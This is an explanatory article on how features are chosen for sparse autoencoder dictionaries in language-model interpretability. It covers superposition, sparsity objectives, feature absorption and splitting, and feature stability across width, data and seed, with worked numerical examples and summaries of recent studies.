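# How features are chosen for an interpretability dictionary, and what counts as a good one

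## What a feature dictionary is and where its features are chosen

A feature dictionary is a set of directions, called features, that researchers use to describe the internal activity of a neural network. It is a tool of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what a network does in terms of its internal parts. A network computes long lists of numbers that people can't read directly. A dictionary rewrites each list as a weighted sum of a few features. Researchers hope that people can then name the features. For example, one might stand for French text and another for references to court cases. Many dictionaries fit the same network, so someone or something has to choose which features to include.

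### Activations, neurons and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and, at each of a series of layers, computes a list of numbers for each token, called the activation. In Pythia-70M, a small open model, the list has 512 numbers, so one can picture it as a point in 512-dimensional space. A direction in that space is a fixed pattern across all the numbers, which may be present strongly, weakly or not at all.

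The neuron is the obvious unit to study. It is a single position in the list at a place where the model applies a simple function to each number separately. Some neurons respond to one recognisable thing, but others are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. In 2022 and 2023 polysemanticity looked like the main obstacle, though recent evidence suggests that neurons are easier to read than such cases imply.

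The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with *n*. A model could therefore give each concept its own direction, with some overlap between them that does little harm if few concepts are present at once.

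In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that this can happen. They trained a tiny network to compress five quantities of unequal importance into two numbers and then recover them. When the quantities were usually all present, the network stored the two most important as directions at right angles and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. They cautioned that it is very unclear how far this carries over to real networks.

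Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition, either. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple counterexample in which two concepts are stored along perpendicular directions and both directions are then rotated by 45 degrees. After the rotation, each neuron responds to both concepts, although the directions remain perpendicular and no information is lost.

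If superposition holds, a model has basic features of its own, here called atoms, that outnumber its neurons. It is less clear what would count as an atom. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions. The first, any function of the input, is too broad, since a mixture of cat and car would qualify. The second, a property that humans understand, excludes whatever people don't yet understand. They worked with the third, a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron, and conceded that it is slightly circular.

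### Why researchers turned to learned dictionaries

One response was to build models without superposition. Bricken and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, tried this and gave it up. Neurons stayed polysemantic even when only one could be active at a time. A simple example shows why. A model has one on-off neuron and four equally common concepts to represent. Only one concept occurs at a time, and each predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires for one concept, the model's average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires for two, the loss falls to ln 2, or about 0.69, so training favors a neuron that fires for two concepts.

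The alternative was to leave the model unchanged and learn a dictionary from its activations afterwards. Standard techniques such as principal component analysis were unsuitable, because they find at most as many directions as the activations have dimensions. In 2022 the AI safety company Conjecture published an interim research report, *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, which described a very simple network that recovered known atoms from artificial data. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) applied the method to two Pythia models in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, and the Anthropic study followed within weeks. Later groups built larger dictionaries and released them for general use. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) trace this development in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*,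 a survey of 138 studies.

### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to rebuild activations from a few active features out of many. It has two halves. The encoder computes how active each feature is:

z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

The decoder uses those numbers to rebuild the activation:

x̂ = b + Dz

Here x is the activation, z holds one number per feature, and b and c are learned offsets. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, which makes those features inactive. Each row of E determines what makes one feature active. The matching column of D is that feature's decoder direction, the vector it adds to the reconstruction. Cunningham and colleagues forced the row and column to be identical, while Bricken and colleagues let them differ.

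Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following loss small on average:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is an L1 sparsity penalty, and the researcher sets its weight λ. Researchers want to limit L0, the number of active features, but finding the best code under such a limit is intractable in general, so they penalize L1 instead. Cunningham and colleagues also fixed the length of every feature's vector, because training could otherwise lower the penalty just by making the vectors longer and the activations smaller.

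This loss has no term for meaning or for what the model later does with the activation. Bricken and colleagues saw the second omission as an advantage because they could use the effects on the model's output as a separate check on the features.

### A worked example

Suppose that an activation has only two numbers and that a dictionary has three features, with decoder directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Set b to zero and let the encoder follow these rules:

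z₁ = ReLU(x₁ − ¾x₂)

z₂ = ReLU(x₂ − ⁴⁄₃x₁)

z₃ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2)

For the activation (2, 0), the encoder gives z = (2, 0, 0), and the decoder returns 2 × (1, 0) = (2, 0). For (3, 4), the encoder gives z = (0, 0, 5), and the decoder returns 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4). Both reconstructions are exact.

The same dictionary can also rebuild (3, 4) exactly from three units of the first feature and four of the second. Any weighted average of this code and the one-feature code works too, such as 1.5 units of the first feature, 2 of the second and 2.5 of the third. All these codes have zero reconstruction error, so the penalty determines which has the lowest loss. With λ = 0.1, the one-feature code has a loss of 0.5 and the two-feature code a loss of 0.7.

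The code that uses only the third feature is correct if the model has an atom along (0.6, 0.8). But the activation would also be (3, 4) if the model's only atoms lay along (1, 0) and (0, 1) and both were present. In that case, the third feature corresponds to nothing in the model.

### Why the data do not settle the choice

Exact reconstruction doesn't determine the dictionary either. Positive amounts of three directions in the plane, at 120 degrees to one another, can reach any point, so they rebuild every activation exactly. For instance, (3, 4) is 5.31 of (1, 0) plus 4.62 of (−0.5, 0.87). Turning all three together by any angle less than 120 degrees gives a different dictionary that also rebuilds every activation exactly. Shi and colleagues use the same arrangement to show a stricter limit. Equal amounts of the three directions add up to zero, so an activation with all three equally present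 is identical to one with none, and no method can tell them apart.

Sparsity rules out many of these alternatives. If activations tend to lie along a few directions, a dictionary that matches those directions can represent an activation with one feature, while a rotated dictionary needs two. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, gives this as the intuitive reason sparsity helps, but adds that reconstruction alone cannot reliably separate two atoms that always occur together.

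Uniqueness requires further assumptions. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) gives a classical condition based on the "spark" of a dictionary, which is the size of the smallest group of features whose directions are linearly dependent. If the spark is greater than 2m, no activation has two different codes with m or fewer active features. The spark is 3 in the worked example, so the condition guarantees uniqueness for one-feature codes but not for two-feature codes.

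Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that the problem can remain even when the dictionary is fixed. For some dictionaries, given any sparse encoder that uses every feature, there is another that is equally accurate but activates different features on some inputs. They also prove that codes become nearly unique under certain conditions, chiefly that the features in use are distinct enough from one another.

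On Conjecture's artificial data, the autoencoder reconstructed the data well when λ was too low but still failed to find the atoms. Conjecture could detect this failure only because it had made the atoms itself, and there is no known set of atoms to check against for a real language model.

### The points at which features are chosen

Before training a dictionary, researchers choose a layer of the model and a site within that layer. As Lamsiyah and colleagues note, the residual stream (the running total that each layer reads from and adds to) contains accumulated information, whereas the output of a single component shows what that component contributes. Researchers also choose the text, and a dictionary is unlikely to gain a feature for something the text hardly mentions. Cunningham and colleagues trained the dictionaries for one of their experiments on about 7 million activations, while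 Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion after finding that more data made features subjectively "sharper".

The training objective mostly determines which features the autoencoder learns. With an L1 penalty, the coefficient λ sets how much reconstruction accuracy the autoencoder gives up for a sparser code. In Conjecture's experiments, the workable values of λ covered almost a factor of ten, and larger dictionaries needed larger values. TopK autoencoders drop the penalty and keep only a fixed number of the most active features on each input.

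Width and L0 are settings too, although under an L1 penalty the researcher controls L0 only indirectly. Both affect which features appear as well as how many, since a broad feature may split into narrower ones or lose some of its cases to a more specific neighbour. For a layer of 512 neurons, Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries ranging in width from 512 to 131,072, then focused on one with 4,096 features. They looked for a single measure to guide such decisions but found none satisfactory, so they combined manual inspection with reconstruction error, the share of tokens on which features were active, and tests on toy models.

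A poor setting can make an autoencoder miss most of the atoms in its data. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite an experiment on artificial data with 128 known atoms, in which a TopK autoencoder recovered 98.4% of the atoms when it kept 20 features per input and 23.4% when it kept 50. Real activations may be less sensitive to the setting, but researchers couldn't see the same loss there because the true atoms are unknown.

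After training, researchers can filter the dictionary by dropping features that never activate or that score badly on some test. Cunningham and colleagues published interpretability scores for the first five features of one dictionary, based on how well a written description predicts when each feature is active. The scores were 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. The researchers did not filter by score, but a cut-off of 0.3 would have kept three of the five features, and a cut-off of 0.5 would have kept two.

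Features are chosen one last time when someone wants to explain a particular behaviour and needs only the relevant part of the dictionary. Cunningham and colleagues studied how a model completes sentences such as "Alice gave a snack to", where an earlier clause has introduced Alice and Bob. They ran the model on a version with a different name in place of Bob and saved the feature activations. Then they ran the original sentence, replaced some features' values with the saved ones, and measured how close the predictions came to those for the altered sentence. They used a search algorithm to rank the features by this measure over 50 examples, and selected the top-ranked ones. The dictionary had not been trained specially for this task.

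An objective, a threshold or a search algorithm usually selects the features in a dictionary. People mostly choose settings and look at samples, and nobody reads 131,072 features one by one before admitting them. Cunningham and colleagues compared their dictionary with other methods on 150 features each, and a language model wrote the descriptions. The case for a dictionary rests on the criteria behind the selection procedure and on the tests that researchers run afterwards.

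Six criteria recur in this work. Some apply to single features and others to a whole dictionary. A dictionary that does well on one criterion may do badly on another.

| Criterion | Question | Asked of |
|---|---|---|
| Sparsity | How few active features are enough to rebuild an activation? | The dictionary |
| Stability | Does the feature appear again after training with another random seed, dataset or width? | A feature or the dictionary |
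| Faithfulness | Does the model compute the same thing when the reconstruction replaces the original activation? | The dictionary |
| Human interpretability | Can a person describe when the feature is active, well enough to predict new cases? | A feature |
| Independence | Does each feature vary separately from the others, or do several carry the same information? | The dictionary |
| Causal effect | Does changing the feature alter the model's output in the way its description implies? | A feature |

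## Which features a sparsity objective prefers

### The case for few active features

Sparsity makes an explanation short. If 50 of 16,000 features are active on a token, a person can understand that activation by looking at only those 50. Sparsity also fits a common picture of how models store information. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) gives the example of the token "Canada", whose activation may be a sum of directions for "country", "North America", "starts with C", "noun" and a few others, while thousands of other concepts are absent. If so, a code with few active features may also be the true one.

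Theory supports this under certain conditions. Suppose many concepts have overlapping directions and we want to recover how strongly each is present. Shi and colleagues report that a single linear map that works for every combination of concepts needs nearly quadratically many dimensions in the number of concepts present at once. A method that searches for sparse codes can succeed with a number of dimensions proportional to the number of concepts present, up to a logarithmic factor.

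Chanin and Garriga-Alonso cite a 2003 theorem by Donoho and Elad, which guarantees that a sparse code is unique if the decoder directions overlap little enough. Let μ be the largest cosine similarity, ignoring sign, between any two decoder directions (0 for perpendicular directions, 1 for parallel ones). If m < ½(1 + 1/μ), an exact code with m active features is sparser than any other exact code. The three-feature dictionary in the earlier worked example has μ = 0.8, so m must be below 1.125, which agrees with the spark condition. For 50 active features, μ would have to be about 0.01 or less. Activations in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, have 2,304 dimensions, which is too few for 16,384 directions to all be that close to perpendicular. The theorem covers the worst case, and typical codes may still be recoverable, but it gives no guarantee for dictionaries of the size researchers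 use.

Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Foundation of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, study the extreme case in which every concept is almost always absent, so nearly every input that contains any concept contains only one. They prove that the reconstruction error becomes negligible exactly when the dictionary perfectly reconstructs each concept on inputs where it occurs alone. Training can still get stuck at a worse dictionary, in which one feature responds to two concepts and another never activates.

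Some concepts, however, never occur alone. For example, every occurrence of "short" is also an occurrence of a word that starts with S. Sparsity causes the most trouble with such pairs, and results about isolated atoms do not cover them.

### Four ways to enforce sparsity

The L1 penalty grows with the strength of each active feature, which makes active features slightly too weak. In the earlier example, the third feature rebuilds the activation (3, 4) exactly at a value of 5, but with λ = 0.1 the loss is lowest at 4.95. The reconstruction error there is 0.0025, and the penalty is 0.005 lower than at 5. In general, the best value is too low by λ/2, and an activation within λ/2 of the offset b gets no active features. The penalty on active features depends on their total strength, not on how many there are, so it is the same for ten features at 0.1 as for one at 1.

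The main alternatives limit the number of active features directly. TopK allows k active features on each input. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) introduced BatchTopK, which keeps the n × k largest values across a batch of n inputs, so each input has k active features only on average. JumpReLU gives each feature its own threshold and sets any value below it to zero. Training adjusts the thresholds under a penalty on a smoothed count of active features.

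Suppose that features A, B and C have the values 5, 4 and 3 on one input and 1, 0.5 and 0.2 on another. The four rules keep different features:

| Rule | Active on the first input | Active on the second input |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, trained with an L1 penalty | A, B, C | A, B, C |
| TopK, k = 2 | A, B | A, B |
| BatchTopK, k = 2 | A, B, C | A |
| JumpReLU, thresholds 2, 0.4 and 3.5 | A, B | B |

ReLU keeps every positive value, so the L1 penalty has to push unwanted values to zero during training. TopK uses the same number of features for a comma as for a meaningful word. *Priors in Time* (2025) argues that TopK implies a separate trade-off between sparsity and accuracy for each input, while BatchTopK implies a single trade-off for the whole batch. BatchTopK can therefore use more features where they help most, but it favours features with large values. JumpReLU has a separate threshold for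 each feature, so it can keep a weak value of one feature and drop a much stronger value of another. This suits concepts that a model represents at different strengths.

After training, a BatchTopK autoencoder uses a single threshold for all features, so it no longer compares inputs with one another. The threshold is the average of the smallest activation kept in each training batch. The result is a JumpReLU autoencoder whose features all share one threshold.

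On Gemma-2-2B, BatchTopK reconstructed activations more accurately than TopK at every k tested. It also reconstructed them more accurately than JumpReLU, but preserved the model's predictions better than JumpReLU only at k = 16. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that BatchTopK and JumpReLU behaved alike at low L0 but diverged at high L0, where JumpReLU did much better at sparse probing, which trains a classifier for a known concept on only a few features. They suspect that JumpReLU's separate threshold for each feature explains the difference.

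### How a specific feature takes over a general one

Suppose a general concept, such as "starts with S", occurs alone on 90 inputs and with a specific concept, such as the word "short", on 10 more. Another 900 inputs contain neither concept and activate neither feature, so the averages below exclude them. If the model's atoms are (1, 0) for the general concept and (0, 1) for the specific one, the activation is (1, 0) on the 90 inputs and (1, 1) on the 10.

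Two dictionaries rebuild all of these activations exactly:

| | Separate features | Absorbing features |
|---|---|---|
| General feature: encoder | ReLU(x₁) | ReLU(x₁ − x₂) |
| General feature: decoder direction | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Specific feature: encoder | ReLU(x₂) | ReLU(x₂) |
| Specific feature: decoder direction | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Active features on the 90 inputs | 1 | 1 |
| Active features on the 10 inputs | 2 | 1 |
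| Mean L0 | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |

The separate features match the atoms, but the absorbing features give the same reconstruction with a sparser code, so a sparsity objective selects the absorbing dictionary. In that dictionary, the general feature does not activate on "short", and the specific feature adds the missing part of the general direction.

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this effect and proved that training can reach it by small steps. Let δ be the share of the general direction that the specific feature has taken over. On the 10 inputs, the general feature then has a value of 1 − δ and the specific feature a value of 1. Reconstruction stays exact for every δ between 0 and 1, while the mean total activation is 0.9 + 0.1(2 − δ). The L1 penalty therefore falls as δ increases, with the total going from 1.10 at δ =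 0 to 1.00 at δ = 1. In the proof, the specific feature's decoder vector can grow longer. If every decoder vector must have length 1, the specific feature needs a value of √2 at δ = 1, and the total still falls, but only to 1.04.

The incentive to absorb remains without the L1 penalty. With TopK and k = 1, the separate features can rebuild only one of the two atoms on each of the 10 inputs, which gives a mean error of 0.10, while the absorbing features have no error. Chanin and colleagues also observed absorption in a BatchTopK autoencoder, in a toy model with 12 atoms and k = 2. The firing rates in that model imply an average of 2.14 active atoms per input, so k was slightly too small. With a large enough k, both dictionaries in the two-concept example are exact and neither has an advantage. In a real model, though, the absorbing dictionary could use the saved activation to represent another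 concept it would otherwise miss.

Absorption can also occur when the hierarchy is imperfect. When Chanin and colleagues let the specific concept occur without the general one 5% of the time, the general feature's activation still fell from 1.00 to 0.67 on inputs that contained both. When they varied the strength of the general concept instead, its feature still activated at 0.22 for a typical input with both concepts, but did not activate when the general concept was weaker than usual.

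The absorbing dictionary works well as a code, but if a person labels its general feature "starts with S", the label is wrong on 10 of the 100 inputs. Someone who relied on a general feature like this to detect deception would miss the cases that had their own, more specific feature.

### Splitting and absorption in trained dictionaries

To look for this in real dictionaries, Chanin and colleagues needed a concept whose correct answer they knew for every token, so they chose the first letter of a word. They prompted Gemma-2-2B with a few examples of words and their first letters, then asked for the first letter of another word. They examined dictionaries with about 16,000 and 65,000 features from Gemma Scope, a public collection from Google DeepMind. For reference, they trained linear probes, simple classifiers that learn from labelled activations. For each letter, they compared the probe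 with the feature whose encoder direction was closest to the probe's.

No dictionary matched the probes. One feature in layer 3 looked like a detector for words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81 (F1 combines the share of detections that are right with the share of true cases found, and 1 is perfect). It did not activate on "short", although the model could spell the word and the probe classified it correctly. Instead, a feature for variants of "short" activated. This second feature's decoder direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of the S feature's, but its activation was about five times as strong, so it added a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

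An ablation showed that the model used this contribution. Removing the "short" feature sharply reduced the model's preference for the letter S over other letters, while removing any other feature made little difference. When the researchers first took the probe's direction out of the "short" feature, removing the rest of the feature had no significant effect. This is stronger evidence than similarity between vectors because it links the absorbed direction to the model's answer.

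Feature splitting is a milder problem. One dictionary had one feature for words that start with a lowercase "l" and another for words that start with an uppercase "L". Each had a clear meaning, and together they covered the letter. To detect splitting, Chanin and colleagues trained a classifier on the best feature for a letter, then on the best two, and so on. They counted an added feature as part of a split if it raised the F1 score by more than 0.03. Splitting was more frequent in sparser dictionaries.

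They then looked for absorption in tokens that the probe classified correctly but that activated none of the letter's split features. They counted a token as absorption if ablating one feature had by far the largest effect on the model's answer and that feature's direction had a similarity above 0.025 with the probe. The absorption rate is the number of tokens counted this way divided by the number that the probe classified correctly.

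Absorption appeared in every dictionary they tested, including L1 and TopK dictionaries they trained on other models. It was more common in wider dictionaries and at lower L0. The measure probably understates the problem, because it ignores cases in which several features share the absorbed direction or the general feature activates only weakly. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because the model has already moved the spelling information to another token by then. The tests used spelling, which has an unusually neat hierarchy, so the rates may not carry over to other concepts.

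### What happens when L0 is wrong

Absorption concerns nested concepts, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso later found that too low an L0 also harms features for concepts that are merely correlated. Their first toy model had five perpendicular atoms, each present on 40% of inputs, so the true L0 was 2. One atom tended to occur with each of the other four. A BatchTopK autoencoder with L0 set to 2 recovered all five atoms. The researchers then started another autoencoder at the correct solution and trained it with L0 set to 1.8. Training moved it away from that solution, and the features for the other four atoms each took on part of the correlated atom.

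When the researchers reversed the correlation, the four features contained a negative amount of that atom instead. Negative correlations are common in language, because most topics exclude most others. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a feature for French poetry that includes a meaningless negative share of "Harry Potter".

A larger toy model with 50 atoms and a true L0 of 11 shows why training does this. With L0 set to 5, a trained dictionary had a mean squared error of 2.73, while a dictionary made of the true atoms had an error of 4.88. When the limit is too low to activate every feature present in an input, a dictionary can reduce its error by mixing into each active feature the others that are likely to occur with it. The researchers also prove that, when L0 is too low, the correct dictionary isn't even a local minimum of the expected error.

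This undermines a standard way to compare autoencoders. Researchers often plot reconstruction error against L0 and prefer the method with the lower curve. In the toy model, they would reject the true dictionary at every L0 below 11.

Too high an L0 also produced mixed features, but many correct ones survived. Later training could also correct an L0 that was too high more easily than one that was too low. An autoencoder that began at an L0 of 20 and moved down to 11 found the true atoms, while one that began at 2 and moved up to 11 kept many wrong features.

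The true L0 is unknown for real models, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose a proxy, the absolute cosine similarity averaged over all pairs of decoder directions. Mixed features share components, so they point in more similar directions. In the toy model, this average was lowest at the true L0. In dictionaries with 32,768 features for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, it rose steeply once L0 fell below about 200, and sparse probing worked best near the same point. Many public autoencoders have an L0 below 100, so the researchers conclude that most are too sparse.

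The evidence for a correct L0 is weaker in language models than in the toy model. In one layer of Gemma-2-2B, the curve was nearly flat over a wide range, so it could rule out low values but not identify the best one. In another layer, an L0 of 750 seemed too high for some features and too low for others. In the earlier spelling study, the best first-letter features occurred at an L0 of roughly 25 to 100, and the best value varied by letter. A single average L0 may therefore not suit every concept. The proxy also relies on the assumption that the model's own atoms are nearly perpendicular.

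### Conditions that every optimal dictionary must meet

These studies start from known atoms or labelled concepts. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, instead derives conditions that any dictionary minimising reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty must meet, whatever the data. He does this by working out when no small change to the features' activations can lower the loss. One consequence is that, for any two features in an optimal dictionary, each is sometimes active without the other.

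For two features A and B, a simplified form of the condition is:

1 − cos θ ≤ the largest value of z_B / mean(z_B) on inputs where A is off

Here θ is the angle between the two decoder directions, z_B is the activation of B, and the mean is over all inputs. If B is active only when A is, the right-hand side is zero, so the condition fails unless the two directions are identical.

In the worked example, let A be the general feature and B the specific one. With separate features, the directions are perpendicular, so the left-hand side is 1. The specific feature is always off when the general one is off, so the right-hand side is 0 and the dictionary can't be optimal. With absorbing features, the angle is 45 degrees and the left-hand side is about 0.29. The specific feature is now active on 10 of the 1,000 inputs while the general one is off, so the right-hand side is 100 and the condition is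 easily met.

Dorrell treats splitting and absorption as two ways to reach the same kind of optimum. Splitting replaces "dog" with a feature for each breed, and these features are never active together. Absorption keeps a feature that looks like "dog" but covers only the dogs that have no feature of their own. Even when a dictionary has a feature for "dog" but none for "labrador", the optimal "dog" feature includes part of the "labrador" direction.

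The absence of a general feature is therefore poor evidence that the model lacks the general concept. An L1 dictionary would lose that feature even if the model stored the general and specific concepts as separate directions.

The same reasoning explains why larger dictionaries have more specific features. If an input activates two features in different directions, a single feature along their sum can rebuild it with less total activation, as when one feature at 5 replaced two at 3 and 4 in the earlier example. If an optimal dictionary is wide enough, it has a separate feature for every ray of data, meaning all activations in the same direction from the offset b. Independent concepts can also merge this way. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a "red triangle" feature that replaces separate features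 for "red" and "triangle".

A sparsity penalty can also split one quantity into two features. Dorrell shows that when the data vary along a single line and the penalty is small, the optimal dictionary uses one feature if the quantity is at its minimum on more than half of the inputs. Otherwise it uses two features with opposite directions, one for high values and one for low. Other researchers had found such opposite pairs in dictionaries for Gemma 2.

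Dorrell tested the pairwise condition on a dictionary of 24,576 features for layer 8 of GPT-2 small, an older OpenAI model. The dictionary was trained on OpenWebText, a collection of English web pages. In a sample of about 65,000 tokens from OpenWebText, he found no violations among roughly 14 million pairs of features. He also found none in other English text, including Wikipedia, but he did find violations in French and German Wikipedia and in computer code.

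One of these pairs shows how a hierarchy can arise on unfamiliar data. In English text, one feature responds to foreign words and the other to grammatical words such as "as" and "like", and they are almost never active together. On French Wikipedia, the foreign-word feature is active on so much of the text that the grammatical feature is never active without it.

Dorrell also applied the layer 8 dictionary to other layers:

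| Layer | Violating pairs | Variance left unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 146 | 0.77 |
| 6 | 22 | 0.47 |
| 7 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 8 (training layer) | 0 | 0.14 |
| 9 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 3 | 1.38 |

Violations became more common with distance, but not evenly. Only three pairs failed at layer 10, even though the reconstruction there was worse than a constant guess. Of the 22 failures at layer 6, 18 involved the same general feature.

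Passing the conditions is weak evidence that a dictionary is optimal, because they are necessary but not sufficient. A single token on which the specific feature is active without the general one can be enough for a pair to pass. The theory also assumes the best possible code for every activation, which an ordinary encoder only approximates. A failure is more informative, since it suggests that the dictionary no longer fits the data.

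### Nesting small dictionaries inside large ones

One way to keep general features is to change the objective, as Bussmann and colleagues did with the Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls. They put the features in a fixed order and choose a series of sizes, which in their main experiment were 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. The first 2,048 features must reconstruct the activation as well as they can on their own, as must the first 6,144, and so on up to the full dictionary. The loss adds up the reconstruction errors at all five sizes.

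The worked example shows why this protects general features. Suppose the general feature comes first and forms the smaller dictionary by itself. With separate features, the smaller dictionary reconstructs the 90 inputs with only the general atom exactly and misses only the specific atom on the other 10, for a mean error of 0.10. With absorbing features, the general feature does not fire on those 10 inputs, so the smaller dictionary misses both atoms, for a mean error of 0.20. The full dictionary is exact in both cases. Absorption adds 0.10 to the loss but lowers an L1 penalty by at most 0.1λ. With λ = 0.1, that reduction is at most 0.01, so the separate features have the lower total loss.

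The protection isn't perfect, because the first feature can still lower the combined error slightly by tilting about three degrees towards the specific atom. It then recovers part of what it would otherwise miss on the 10 inputs. This is a small case of the mixing that *Feature Hedging* (2025) describes in dictionaries with too few features. The innermost level of a Matryoshka SAE is such a dictionary by design, so the weight that researchers give to each level's error affects how much mixing occurs.

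After a test on artificial data, Bussmann and colleagues compared ordinary dictionaries with a Matryoshka SAE on a small language model trained on children's stories. In an ordinary dictionary of 300 features, one feature activated on female words, including "she", "girl" and the names "Lily" and "Sue". In an ordinary dictionary of 1,000 features, the corresponding feature did not activate on "Lily", which had its own feature. A Matryoshka SAE with about 25,000 features also had specific features for "Lily" and "Sue", but its general feature for female words still activated on those names.

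Bussmann and colleagues ran the spelling test on Gemma-2-2B with an L0 of 40. The absorption rate was 0.05 for the Matryoshka SAE and 0.49 for a BatchTopK autoencoder of the same width. The Matryoshka SAE needed one feature per letter on average, and the BatchTopK autoencoder needed three. That L0 is well below the 200 or so that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso favour for the same layer, and low L0 makes absorption worse in ordinary dictionaries. However, the Matryoshka SAE kept its advantage at the other sparsity levels that Bussmann and colleagues tested.

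Because of its nested errors, the Matryoshka SAE explained slightly less of the variance in the activations than BatchTopK (70% against 72% at an L0 of 40) and took about 50% longer to train. It does worse on the usual plot of error against sparsity, although it keeps more of the features that people look for. Researchers also have to choose the sizes of the levels, which determine how many features must be general. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nesting doesn't guarantee that the same useful features will appear in another training run or at another sparsity level.

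## How width, data and random seed change the features

If a model has atoms and training finds them, the same features should reappear when a researcher changes the random seed, the training text or the width of the dictionary. Features that reappear are called stable. Stability is a convenient criterion because researchers can measure it without labels or known atoms. It is also evidence about whether there is one correct set of features.

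In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete (it leaves out no feature the model needs) and atomic (none of its features breaks down into smaller ones). They argue that sparse autoencoders fail on completeness and atomicity, and they built a test for each.

### Moving features between dictionaries

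Stitching tests whether a dictionary is complete. Leask and colleagues trained eight dictionaries for layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with widths from 768 to 98,304. A reconstruction is a sum with one term for each active feature, so researchers can add a feature's term from a wide dictionary to the reconstruction from a narrower one. Leask's team added the features of the 1,536-feature dictionary to the 768-feature dictionary, one at a time, and measured how each changed the reconstruction error.

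Adding some features to the smaller dictionary lowered its reconstruction error, and adding others raised it. A feature helps if it carries information that the smaller dictionary lacks. If the smaller dictionary already has a feature for the same thing, the reconstruction counts it twice and gets worse. The similarity between decoder directions predicted the outcome fairly well. Features whose closest match in the smaller dictionary had a cosine similarity below 0.7 tended to help, and those above 0.7 tended to hurt. The researchers call the first group novel features and the second reconstruction features. Of the 1,536 features, 657 were novel, and adding all 657 cut the error by almost 10%.

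One novel feature in the larger dictionary responds to the phrase "make sure". Its nearest neighbours in the smaller dictionary have a similarity of only about 0.3. The smaller dictionary's error is 0.59 higher when this feature is active than when it isn't, compared with 0.29 for the larger one. The larger dictionary seems to have at least partly captured something that the smaller one misses.

Reconstruction features have to replace features in the smaller dictionary. To match them, Leask and colleagues linked every pair of features with a similarity above the threshold, which sorted the features into connected groups. They then swapped each group's features from the smaller dictionary for those from the larger one. By adding novel features and then swapping groups, they moved gradually from 768 features to 1,536, and in three more stages to 12,288. The swaps almost always lowered L0, so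 the larger dictionaries represented much the same information with fewer active features.

In some groups, one feature of the larger dictionary resembled several features of the smaller one. This is the reverse of feature splitting, because separate features had merged, as "red" and "triangle" merged into "red triangle" in the earlier example.

### Breaking features into parts

If large dictionaries contain merged features, it should be possible to split those features. Leask and colleagues tried this with a meta-SAE, a sparse autoencoder trained on the decoder directions of another autoencoder. Theirs learned 2,304 meta-features from the 49,152 directions of one GPT-2 dictionary, with about four active for each direction.

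A feature for Albert Einstein, for example, broke down into meta-features for science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German, electricity, and words that start with a capital E. The meta-features for a rugby feature included sports, Ireland, and words that start with R.

To check such readings, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini write descriptions of the features and meta-features. They then showed it the descriptions of the meta-features active for one feature and asked it to pick that feature's description from five options. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 features, compared with 20% expected from guessing. The meta-features also resembled features from an ordinary dictionary of similar size. When the researchers replaced each meta-feature's direction with its nearest ordinary counterpart and retrained the encoder, reconstruction worsened only slightly.

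The breakdown is incomplete, since the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. The Einstein direction overlaps geometrically with directions for science and for German, but the experiment doesn't test whether the model builds "Einstein" from those parts or ever uses them separately.

Dictionaries of equal width agreed much better with one another. In a comparison of such dictionaries for GPT-2, 94% of features had a counterpart with a similarity above 0.7. This test may overstate the agreement, because several features can share a counterpart, but it suggests that the differences came mostly from width. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several widths and keeping the one that suits the task. In their probing tests, the relation between width and accuracy varied across the eight datasets.

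### Training again with another seed

Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose reported much lower agreement in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025). They trained autoencoders that differed only in the random seed used to set their initial weights. For a dictionary of about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features appeared under different seeds. They concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activations but should not be treated as a list of the features the model really uses.

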